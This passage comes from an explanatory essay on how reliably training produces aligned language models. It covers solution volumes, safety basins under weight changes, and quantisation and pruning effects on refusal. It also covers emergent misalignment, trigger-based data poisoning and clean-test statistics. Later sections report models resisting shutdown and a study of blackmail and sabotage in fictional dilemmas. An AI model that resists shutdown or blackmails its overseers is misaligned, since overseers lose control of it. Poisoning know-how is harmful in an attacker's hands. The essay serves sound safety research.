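| $x^2+y^2$ | A point | 1 | 1 | 0.0000031 |
| $x^2$ | A line | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0040 |
| $x^2y^2$ | Two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 | 0.0316 |

For $x^2+y^2$, the near-solutions fill a disc of radius 0.001, with an area of $\pi e$. For $x^2y^2$, they are the points where $|xy|$ is at most $\sqrt{e}$, or 0.001. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, $y$ can take any value up to 1 while $x$ is below 0.001, and values up to $0.001/x$ after that. Adding up the four quarters gives

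$$4\sqrt{e}\left(1 + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac{1}{e}\right) \approx 0.0316.$$

The losses $x^2+y^2$, $x^2$ and $x^2y^2$ all have exact solution sets of measure zero, but $x^2y^2$ has about 10,000 times as much near-solution area as $x^2+y^2$. It also has about eight times as much as $x^2$, even though the solution sets of $x^2$ and $x^2y^2$ are both one-dimensional. The extra area is mostly around the point where the lines $x=0$ and $y=0$ cross, because $x^2y^2$ is especially flat there.

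The exponent $\lambda$ describes only the limit of small tolerances. If one kind of solution has a volume of $1000e$ at tolerance $e$ and another has $0.001\sqrt{e}$, the second has the lower $\lambda$ but the smaller volume at every tolerance above $10^{-12}$.

### What Bayesian learning would prefer

The volume law also applies to *Bayesian learning*, which starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on the data. After $n$ examples, the total probability of the networks near a solution with average loss $\ell$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-n\ell}\,n^{-\lambda}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. When two solutions have equal losses, the one with the lower learning coefficient $\lambda$ is more probable, a point that *Patterning* (2026) makes about the different algorithms a network might learn. If their coefficients differ by 5, the odds in its favour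 after 10,000 examples are about $10^{20}$ to 1.

A low coefficient can outweigh a small error. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss of zero and $\lambda=10$, while a simpler one that ignores rare exceptions has a loss of 0.001 and $\lambda=5$. Leaving constants aside, Bayesian learning favours the simpler solution until there are about 55,000 examples. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies this trade-off to alignment. It argues that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, so developers need to know how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure generalises. If an intended rule has many exceptions, a model might learn a simpler rule that fits the data nearly as well.

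*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, which is how networks are trained. The two kinds of learning can give very different results even with a single weight. Let the loss be $|x+1|$ for $x$ between $-2$ and 0, and $(x-1)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 2. With very small steps, gradient descent from a uniform random start ends near $-1$ half the time and near 1 half the time, because the ridge between the two valleys is at zero. But 99 per cent of the weights with a loss below 0.0001 are near 1, because that valley has a much wider floor. Only experiments can show whether real training finds solutions in proportion to their volume.

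### Sampling tests

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared training with random sampling. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times from random starts, stopping each run when the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible ways to label those 100 images.

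A few tens of these labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the runs. Mingard and colleagues then estimated how often each labelling would occur among random networks that fit the training images. Hardly any random networks would fit 10,000 images, so instead of sampling them, they used a mathematical approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide layers. The same few tens of labellings dominated, and for these the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for the trained networks and 1.61 per cent for the random ones. Results were broadly similar with other network designs, data and optimisers, though these made small but measurable differences.

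Later tests gave conflicting results. One group drew random weights until a network fit a training set of up to 32 images, and these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Another group estimated volumes with much more data and mostly found that typical well-fitting networks generalised about as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights could only be $+1$ or $-1$, using a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The steering needed to visit all levels equally gives an estimate of how many networks have each accuracy.

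The table gives their results for the smallest network, which had about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training images perfectly. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
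| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With more data, the advantage of gradient descent shrank from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. It was still substantial at 600 images, so volume explains only part of what training finds at this scale. The network's design matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simple model of a neural network, the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

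### Measuring the volume around one network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely random initialisation is to produce a network that behaves almost exactly like a given trained one. The method starts at the trained weights, moves in many random directions until the network's outputs change by more than a set amount, and converts the distances into a probability. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

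Random directions tend to miss the few long ones that contribute most of the volume, so the method usually underestimates it. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how accurate their estimates are. Even if the exponent is far too large, random sampling would practically never produce this model.

Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute figures. The estimated volume fell as training went on. An image classifier trained to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set also had a smaller estimated volume than a normally trained one. These results fit what Scherlis and Belrose call the *basin volume hypothesis*, that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's probability at initialisation. They think training probably does not match Bayesian learning in every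 detail, since gradient descent distributes probability differently within a region.

The hypothesis concerns the total volume of each kind of solution. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that this total can be large even if each solution's volume is small, as long as there are many solutions. A small volume around one honest network would therefore not show that training rarely produces honest networks.

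### What this has contributed to alignment

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that volume estimates could eventually reveal backdoors or scheming. EleutherAI, the research group where both work, later found that the estimates poorly distinguished deliberately misaligned models from aligned ones, and it has no current plans to continue this research. It also trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face. Networks with two different activation functions had similar volumes but differed in how often they learned to generalise. These results count against one way of measuring volume, but the basin volume hypothesis could still be true.

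These sampling tests start from random weights, while developers usually start alignment training from a pretrained model, so the result would also have to hold from a pretrained start. The relevant volume is then that of the solutions reachable from the pretrained weights, and each kind of solution could occupy a very different share of that volume than it would from a random start.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They varied the learning schedule for one such task to look for solutions that fit the data as well but were better aligned outside the task. They found no strong examples with a similar or lower training loss. Better-aligned solutions may still exist, since changing the schedule explores only a small part of the zero-loss set. If so, they seem to occupy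 little of the region that ordinary fine-tuning reaches from the same starting point.

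## How far aligned behaviour extends around a trained model

Fine-tuning on another task moves a model along one path through parameter space. Researchers have also moved models in random directions, and in the most damaging direction they could find, to learn how far the parameters can change before a model loses its aligned behaviour.

When a definition includes a tolerance, a model that meets it comfortably will still meet it after small enough changes to its weights, but only experiments can show how large those changes can be. Researchers change the weights by a known amount, rerun the tests and record how much change makes the behaviour fail.

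The direction of a change to the weights can matter far more than its size. Suppose a network has a billion weights and refuses harmful requests as long as one particular weight moves by less than 0.01. A random step of length 100 spreads over all the weights and typically changes that one by about 0.003, so the network still refuses after 99.8 per cent of such steps. But changing that weight alone by 0.01 ends the refusals. The largest ball around this network that contains only refusing networks therefore has a radius of 0.01, even though the set of refusing networks extends much further in nearly every direction.

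### Random steps and the worst step

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They moved each model's weights along random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. At each point they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and searched its replies for refusal phrases.

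All four models kept refusing for some distance from their original weights, then stopped abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusal survives a *safety basin*. It is not a basin of attraction, because nothing pulls an altered model back to its original weights. Scores on maths, history and policy questions peaked at the original weights and declined gradually, with no such flat region.

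Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of about the same size. They found basins for safety and also for maths, coding and general knowledge. They then optimised the direction of a fixed-length step to do as much damage as possible. Along that direction, every capability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. They scaled the steps in random directions to the same length, so the difference in damage came from the direction.

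The sharp edge depends partly on how researchers score the answers. A model's probability of refusing can fall steadily without changing its answer, until another reply becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues saw basins when they marked each answer as right or wrong, but a smooth landscape when they measured likelihoods. They argue that scoring isn't the whole explanation, because answers inside a basin often changed in wording but stayed correct.

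For Qwen2.5-7B, researchers concluded with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Testing 44 random directions without a failure would be enough to support that conclusion. Ruling out harmful directions that make up one in 10,000 would take about 46,000 such tests, and the worst direction may be far rarer. The 90 per cent also refers only to directions around one trained model, tested on one set of prompts, so it can't be read as a share of networks or training runs.

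Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. It applies to a *smoothed* model, which adds fresh random noise to its weights before it answers. Let $p$ be the smoothed model's average safety score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and $D$ the total distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. After fine-tuning, the average score is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

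where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.003$. The guaranteed score then drops to 50 per cent once the weights have moved by 0.0038. But the noise itself moves seven billion weights by a total distance of about 250, roughly 65,000 times as far. The guarantee is therefore consistent with a region that is very wide in most directions and extremely thin in a few.

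Both teams found wider basins in larger models. That is some reason to expect basins in models much larger than the ones they tested, but it isn't evidence that the worst direction becomes safer.

### Rounding and removing weights

People who run models on laptops and phones usually compress them first. *Quantisation* compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, it rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether any effect on refusal comes from the size of the rounding error or from its particular pattern.

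The study covered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), 4-bit rounding cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent. The rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In another test, which supplied the first words of a compliant reply, rounding raised the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that continued into harmful content from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent, according to an AI judge. Human labels gave a larger but much less precise estimate of the increase. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

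Kaya then replaced the rounding error in the two affected models with random errors of the same size. Across six replacements per model, the rates moved in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. When Kaya instead multiplied the real error by factors from −1 to 2, behaviour changed almost in proportion, rather than staying constant and then changing abruptly. At half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 percentage points less often, although its predictions on ordinary text had barely changed.

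Rounding to 8 bits did not significantly change the overall rates, but it changed the judge's verdict on between 3 and 10 per cent of prompts. Whether a model's behaviour counts as surviving such a change therefore depends on whether the behaviour is defined by the refusal rate or by the answer to each prompt.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports a related test that rounds the intermediate results a model stores while processing text and leaves the weights unchanged. The table shows how often four of the models refused 320 harmful requests.

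| Model | No extra rounding | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Gemma's refusal rate drops sharply between 3 and 2 bits, while DeepSeek's declines in two stages. At 4 bits, DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was only 2.2 percentage points lower, but it complied with 13.3 per cent of the requests it had previously refused.

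Removing parts of a network can do more damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), small language models from every family tested refused fewer unsafe prompts after whole layers were removed, with refusal rates falling from 66–97 per cent to 29–51 per cent. Retraining the shortened Qwen model on data that included safety examples restored its original behaviour, including its refusal of about half of harmless prompts. A retraining method that used no safety examples left it refusing 50 per cent of unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones.

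How often a pruned model refuses harmful prompts also depends on which parts are removed. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that, when it detects a harmful prompt, spares the structures most involved in refusal. Refusal rates were up to 50 per cent higher than under a standard pruning method using the same amount of compute.

### The directions fine-tuning takes

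Ordinary fine-tuning falls somewhere between a random step and the worst one. Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The developer's update looked much like a random direction, with a wide safe region. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, produced a narrower region with a sharper edge. After ten training steps on harmful examples, the model's refusals collapsed quickly while its maths and coding scores held up.

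Peng and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 0.2 to 85.2 per cent. When they trained it on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, the rate stayed at 0.2 per cent. Their plots of the weights during training show that the run with only harmful data left the safety basin, while the mixed run stayed inside it.

Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, which is puzzling if refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation. They assume that an aligned skill depends on a few directions along which even a small movement damages it. If there are 100 such directions in a network with a billion weights, a random step puts on average only one ten-millionth of its squared length into them.

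Fine-tuning may at first avoid those directions just as well, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path towards them. In the theory, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. If it grows at exactly that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

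Springer and colleagues call this fragility an intrinsic property of gradient descent. That claim is stronger than what their theorem shows, because the theorem assumes that the fine-tuning loss bends the path in this way. A loss that includes safety examples can pull the path back, which may be why Peng and colleagues' mixed run stayed safe.

Developers may also be able to widen the safe region. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, start with an aligned model, measure its loss at pairs of points on opposite sides of the current weights, and move the weights towards the side with lower loss. They report that a few such steps make safety behaviour more robust to perturbation. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model throughout pretraining, and the model lost less of its ability in later fine-tuning. Both methods improve the average result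 over random changes, so they may do much less against a change chosen to cause harm.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*.

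Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on wrong answers in any of these areas produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

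Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

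Very small changes can produce emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, induced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by changing only nine layers. Each change was a *rank-1 adapter*, a matrix formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, which is added to the layer's weight matrix. The aligned region around that model is therefore thin in at least one direction that ordinary training can find.

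A model could fit the insecure code equally well by learning to write bad code and nothing else. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Soligo's team later argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than this narrow kind. Zhang and colleagues' failure to find well-aligned solutions by varying the training schedule also suggests this. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues suggest that misalignment spreads because networks store features in overlapping directions, so training that strengthens one feature also strengthens harmful ones close to it.

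Broad misalignment still has limits. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of $-0.73$ between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

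A model can also have more than one harmful direction. In an Olmo model, the internal shifts caused by training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The shifts from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of $-0.04$. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A defence that blocks one known direction may therefore fail against another, or even increase misalignment.

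This misalignment seems easy to reverse in some cases. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 benign examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. In their initial results, reported in *An Emergent Mirage*, about 40 good examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice.

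However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Their result shows that a quick reversal can depend on a superficial feature of the data, but they tested only one model, so it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result.

### Drift back towards pretraining

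Alignment training uses far less data than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes aligned behaviour easier to undo. Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Training on a small new dataset changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast.

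The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also assumes the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but during the unsafe training their safety fell faster at first, then more slowly, and ended up lower than that of models with less safe training. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. These results suggest that greater scale might make alignment easier to undo with fine-tuning, even though it lets aligned behaviour survive more random noise in the weights.

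However, the unsafe examples directly trained the models to be less safe, so this experiment doesn't isolate a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues came closer to isolating it in their other test, where they saved a model at three stages of fine-tuning and trained each version on text that another had written. Training a later version on an earlier one's text gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the losses are hard to compare because one version's text may simply be easier to predict. A more direct test would fine-tune aligned models on unrelated data and measure whether their answers move towards those of the pretrained model.

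### When clean data strengthen a bad effect

The effect of a mixture of datasets can be very different from the effects of its parts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. An ordinary copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

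The extra training steps don't explain this, since training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long had no effect. The table shows the same pattern in other settings. Each figure is the rate of the unwanted behaviour when the test input contains the *trigger*, a feature that appears in all the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones.

| Poisoned examples | Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
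|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names for birds | Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that exploit a flawed grading rule | Broad misalignment | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled images of handwritten digits | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Suppose a network predicts the trait from two features, the task with strength 3 and the trigger with strength 1, and training favours small weights. In the poisoned data the two features always occur together, so the weights $a$ and $b$ need only satisfy $3a+b=1$. The smallest solution is $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, so the predicted trait is only 0.1 on an unrelated question that contains the trigger. Adding clean data, where the task appears without the trigger or the trait, forces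 $a=0$ and therefore $b=1$, so the trigger alone produces the full trait.

A developer who fine-tunes on each dataset separately and finds no harm can therefore get a harmful model from the mixture. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect, which also required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

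The evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and a small image classifier, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The effect isn't universal even in these models. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, one run of Gemma learned to answer in German 74 per cent of the time.

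## What each answer implies for the reliability of training

A company can run only a few full training runs and a finite number of tests before it releases a model, and it will keep updating the model afterwards. How much anyone can rely on the result depends on whether the desired property is open and dense, open but uncommon, or measure-zero.

### An open and dense property

A property that holds on an open dense set survives small enough changes to the network, but training may still rarely produce it, because an open dense set can have small measure, such as a union of tiny intervals around the rational numbers. The guarantee is much stronger if the exceptions also have measure zero, as they do for a property defined by finitely many real-analytic conditions. Under the assumptions of the theorem about prompt collisions, a finite run of gradient descent from a random start then produces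 the property with probability one. This remains true if the developer repeats the run, trains on slightly wrong data or fine-tunes the result. The developer would mainly need to test whether the theorem's assumptions hold, such as exact arithmetic, and would not have to build in a constraint or keep correcting the network.

Few useful safety properties can be like this. The probability that a network complies with a given shutdown request is a continuous function of its weights. If one network complies only 12 per cent of the time, every network with sufficiently similar weights complies less than half the time, so the networks that comply more than 99 per cent of the time are not dense. A single clear failure therefore rules out this answer for that request and network design, and Schlatter and colleagues' experiments produced several. The answer remains possible for properties such as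 having some strict preference about shutdown, whatever that preference is.

### An open property that few runs have

Suppose 10 per cent of training runs produce a system with the desired property. A developer who does ten runs has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and 29 runs raise that to 95 per cent. That many runs may be affordable for a short fine-tuning stage but not for pretraining. The developer also has to recognise the successful run, which depends heavily on the tests.

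Small errors in the data do no harm if they move the final weights by less than the margin. Better data can also raise the 10 per cent figure. In the three-weight example, earlier training that moved the centre of the starting values from 0 to 2 raised the share of honest runs from 50 to 97.7 per cent.

A successful network has some margin, so its test results remain valid after a slight update, but repeated updates can use up that margin. The two-weight network with a score difference of 6 can lose about 1.4 before its compliance drops below 99 per cent. If every update lowers the difference by 0.1, compliance falls below that level at the fifteenth update. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower the difference by 0.1, the typical total change reaches 1.4 only after about 200 updates. Regular retesting may be enough in the second case, but the first requires continuing correction.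 The definition used here allows a system to ignore 1 per cent of shutdown requests. If even that failure rate is unacceptable, the developer needs a constraint outside the network.

### A measure-zero property

If the property has measure zero, the outcome of training depends on whether the loss pulls the weights towards it. If it does, every run can end close to the target, and small data errors move the endpoint only slightly. The two-weight network trained on clean data never reaches $p=1$, but all its runs exceed 99 per cent. Measure zero is then no particular problem for a developer who accepts a tolerance.

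Where training only approximates the target, its reliability depends on the width of the tolerated band. One of the agents described earlier leaves its shutdown button alone only if the value it places on shutting down is between 9.775 and 10.025. If training aims for the exact tie at 10 and misses by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 59 per cent of runs land in the band. An agent that gives up a tenth as much by interfering has a band a tenth as wide, and only about 10 per cent of its runs succeed. For an agent that gives up nothing, the success rate is zero.

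Tests can't confirm an exact tie between the value of shutting down and the value of carrying on, because any measurement has some error. Even if training achieves a tie, a later update will usually break it. A built-in constraint is most valuable here. The developer can compute the first value from the second, so that the two match after every update, or place the safeguard outside the network. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a commercial use of the second method, aimed at misuse rather than shutdown. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong additional safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Such safeguards can also make mistakes. The classifiers in the previous version, Fable 5.1, block some harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

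If the developer can neither write down the constraint nor enforce it from outside, the remaining option is to keep correcting the system. This works only if each round of correction removes more error than the updates add.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a model fails a randomly chosen test with probability $f$. It passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

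$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. In that sense, $n$ tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
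|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

However many tests a model passes, the upper limit they place on its failure rate stays above zero. A model that fails on average once in 60,000 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. Testing can therefore support the claim that a model almost never lies, but not the claim that it never lies, which a single lie would refute.

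The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If a company writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the 3,000 tests count as only 30. The limit then rises from 0.1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. The calculation further assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that accepts shutdown in 3,000 ordinary conversations might still resist it during a week-long software project.

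The limit applies to a single network. To estimate how often a training method works, the developer has to apply the same formula to training runs instead of tests. One successful run is compatible with a method that fails 95 per cent of the time. Five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, nine with up to 28 per cent, and 29 with up to about 10 per cent.

### Selecting a model that passes

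Developers usually test models to choose which one to release. Suppose 10 per cent of training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes every aligned model and 20 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 aligned models pass, and so do 180 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability $100/280$, or about 36 per cent.

By Bayes' rule, passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 5, the ratio of the aligned models' pass rate to the misaligned models' pass rate. Passing a second test with the same pass rates multiplies the odds by 5 again, but only if the misaligned models that passed the first test are no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second.

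| Aligned share of runs | After one test | After two independent tests | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 36% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

The top row is the measure-zero case for a property that training doesn't reach exactly. Testing can't help there, because training never produces a model with the property. In the other rows, better training reduces how much the tests must filter out, so a method that aligns half its runs can rely on much weaker tests.

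A developer who retrains until a model passes will need between three and four attempts on average, and the model that passes will still be aligned with a probability of 36 per cent. Training against the test can lower that probability. If misaligned models learn to pass 80 per cent of the time and no more of them become aligned, it falls to 12 per cent.

### Equal scores in training, different behaviour outside it

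The shares in these examples are invented. Researchers can estimate the real shares only by repeating training, and they have long found by doing so that models with nearly equal test scores can behave differently outside the test.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a training method *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy was almost the same across the classifiers on ordinary test images but varied much more on some sets of distorted images. The researchers found similar differences in medical imaging and language processing.

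Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that what training leaves unspecified can include an agent's goal. Besides CoinRun, they used a maze in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, agents often ran to the corner anyway. The agents could still navigate the maze, so a test of ability would not have exposed the problem.

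Current studies find the same kind of variation in newer systems. Harris and colleagues found it in their runs on flattery, and *Functional Graphs* reports reinforcement-learning runs whose success rates differed more than twofold. Chang and colleagues found that repeating pretraining also changes which requests a model refuses, so a company that repeats it can't rely on the earlier model's test results.

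With differences this large, a thousand extra tests of one model add little to what researchers know about the method. They would learn more by spreading the tests over 50 runs, 20 to each. If none of the 50 turned out badly, they could be 95 per cent confident that at most about 6 per cent of runs are bad, provided 20 tests are enough to spot a bad one. But most studies of language models use fewer than ten seeds. Comparisons between successive commercial models are no substitute, because developers change the data and methods as well as the seed.

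### Shutdown resistance and the wording of the request

The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues also shows how much an estimated failure rate depends on the prompt. Thorstad reports that without any instruction about shutdown, the three most capable of the thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept solving problems after the warning between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction in the user's prompt to allow shutdown reduced this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt explicitly put shutdown before the current task, and fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

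Rajamanoharan and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining how to shut down. They got the same result by telling the model that the developers were shutting it down to delete it and replace it with a more capable one. A model trying to preserve itself should have kept resisting, so this is good evidence that the original behaviour was mostly an attempt to finish the assigned work.

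Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that this is one study of one task. He takes the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a reasonable reply to arguments about catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about reliability. An operator in a hurry may not choose the clearest wording, and one model in thirteen that resists is a high rate for anyone who needs a particular model to stop. The $3/n$ rule also applies to the rate of zero after clarification, so a hundred trials without resistance would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per cent.

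### Alignment training beyond its own examples

Good test results mean more if the training data look nothing like the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal unethically. In the best-known one, the model reads emails revealing that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can try blackmail. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

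The table gives the average rate of such misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4 after further training on different data. A token is a word or word fragment.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
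| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The first set of examples had little effect even though the AI resisted temptation in every one of them. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using one twenty-eighth as much text, even though in the advice conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. Most of the benefit came from a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

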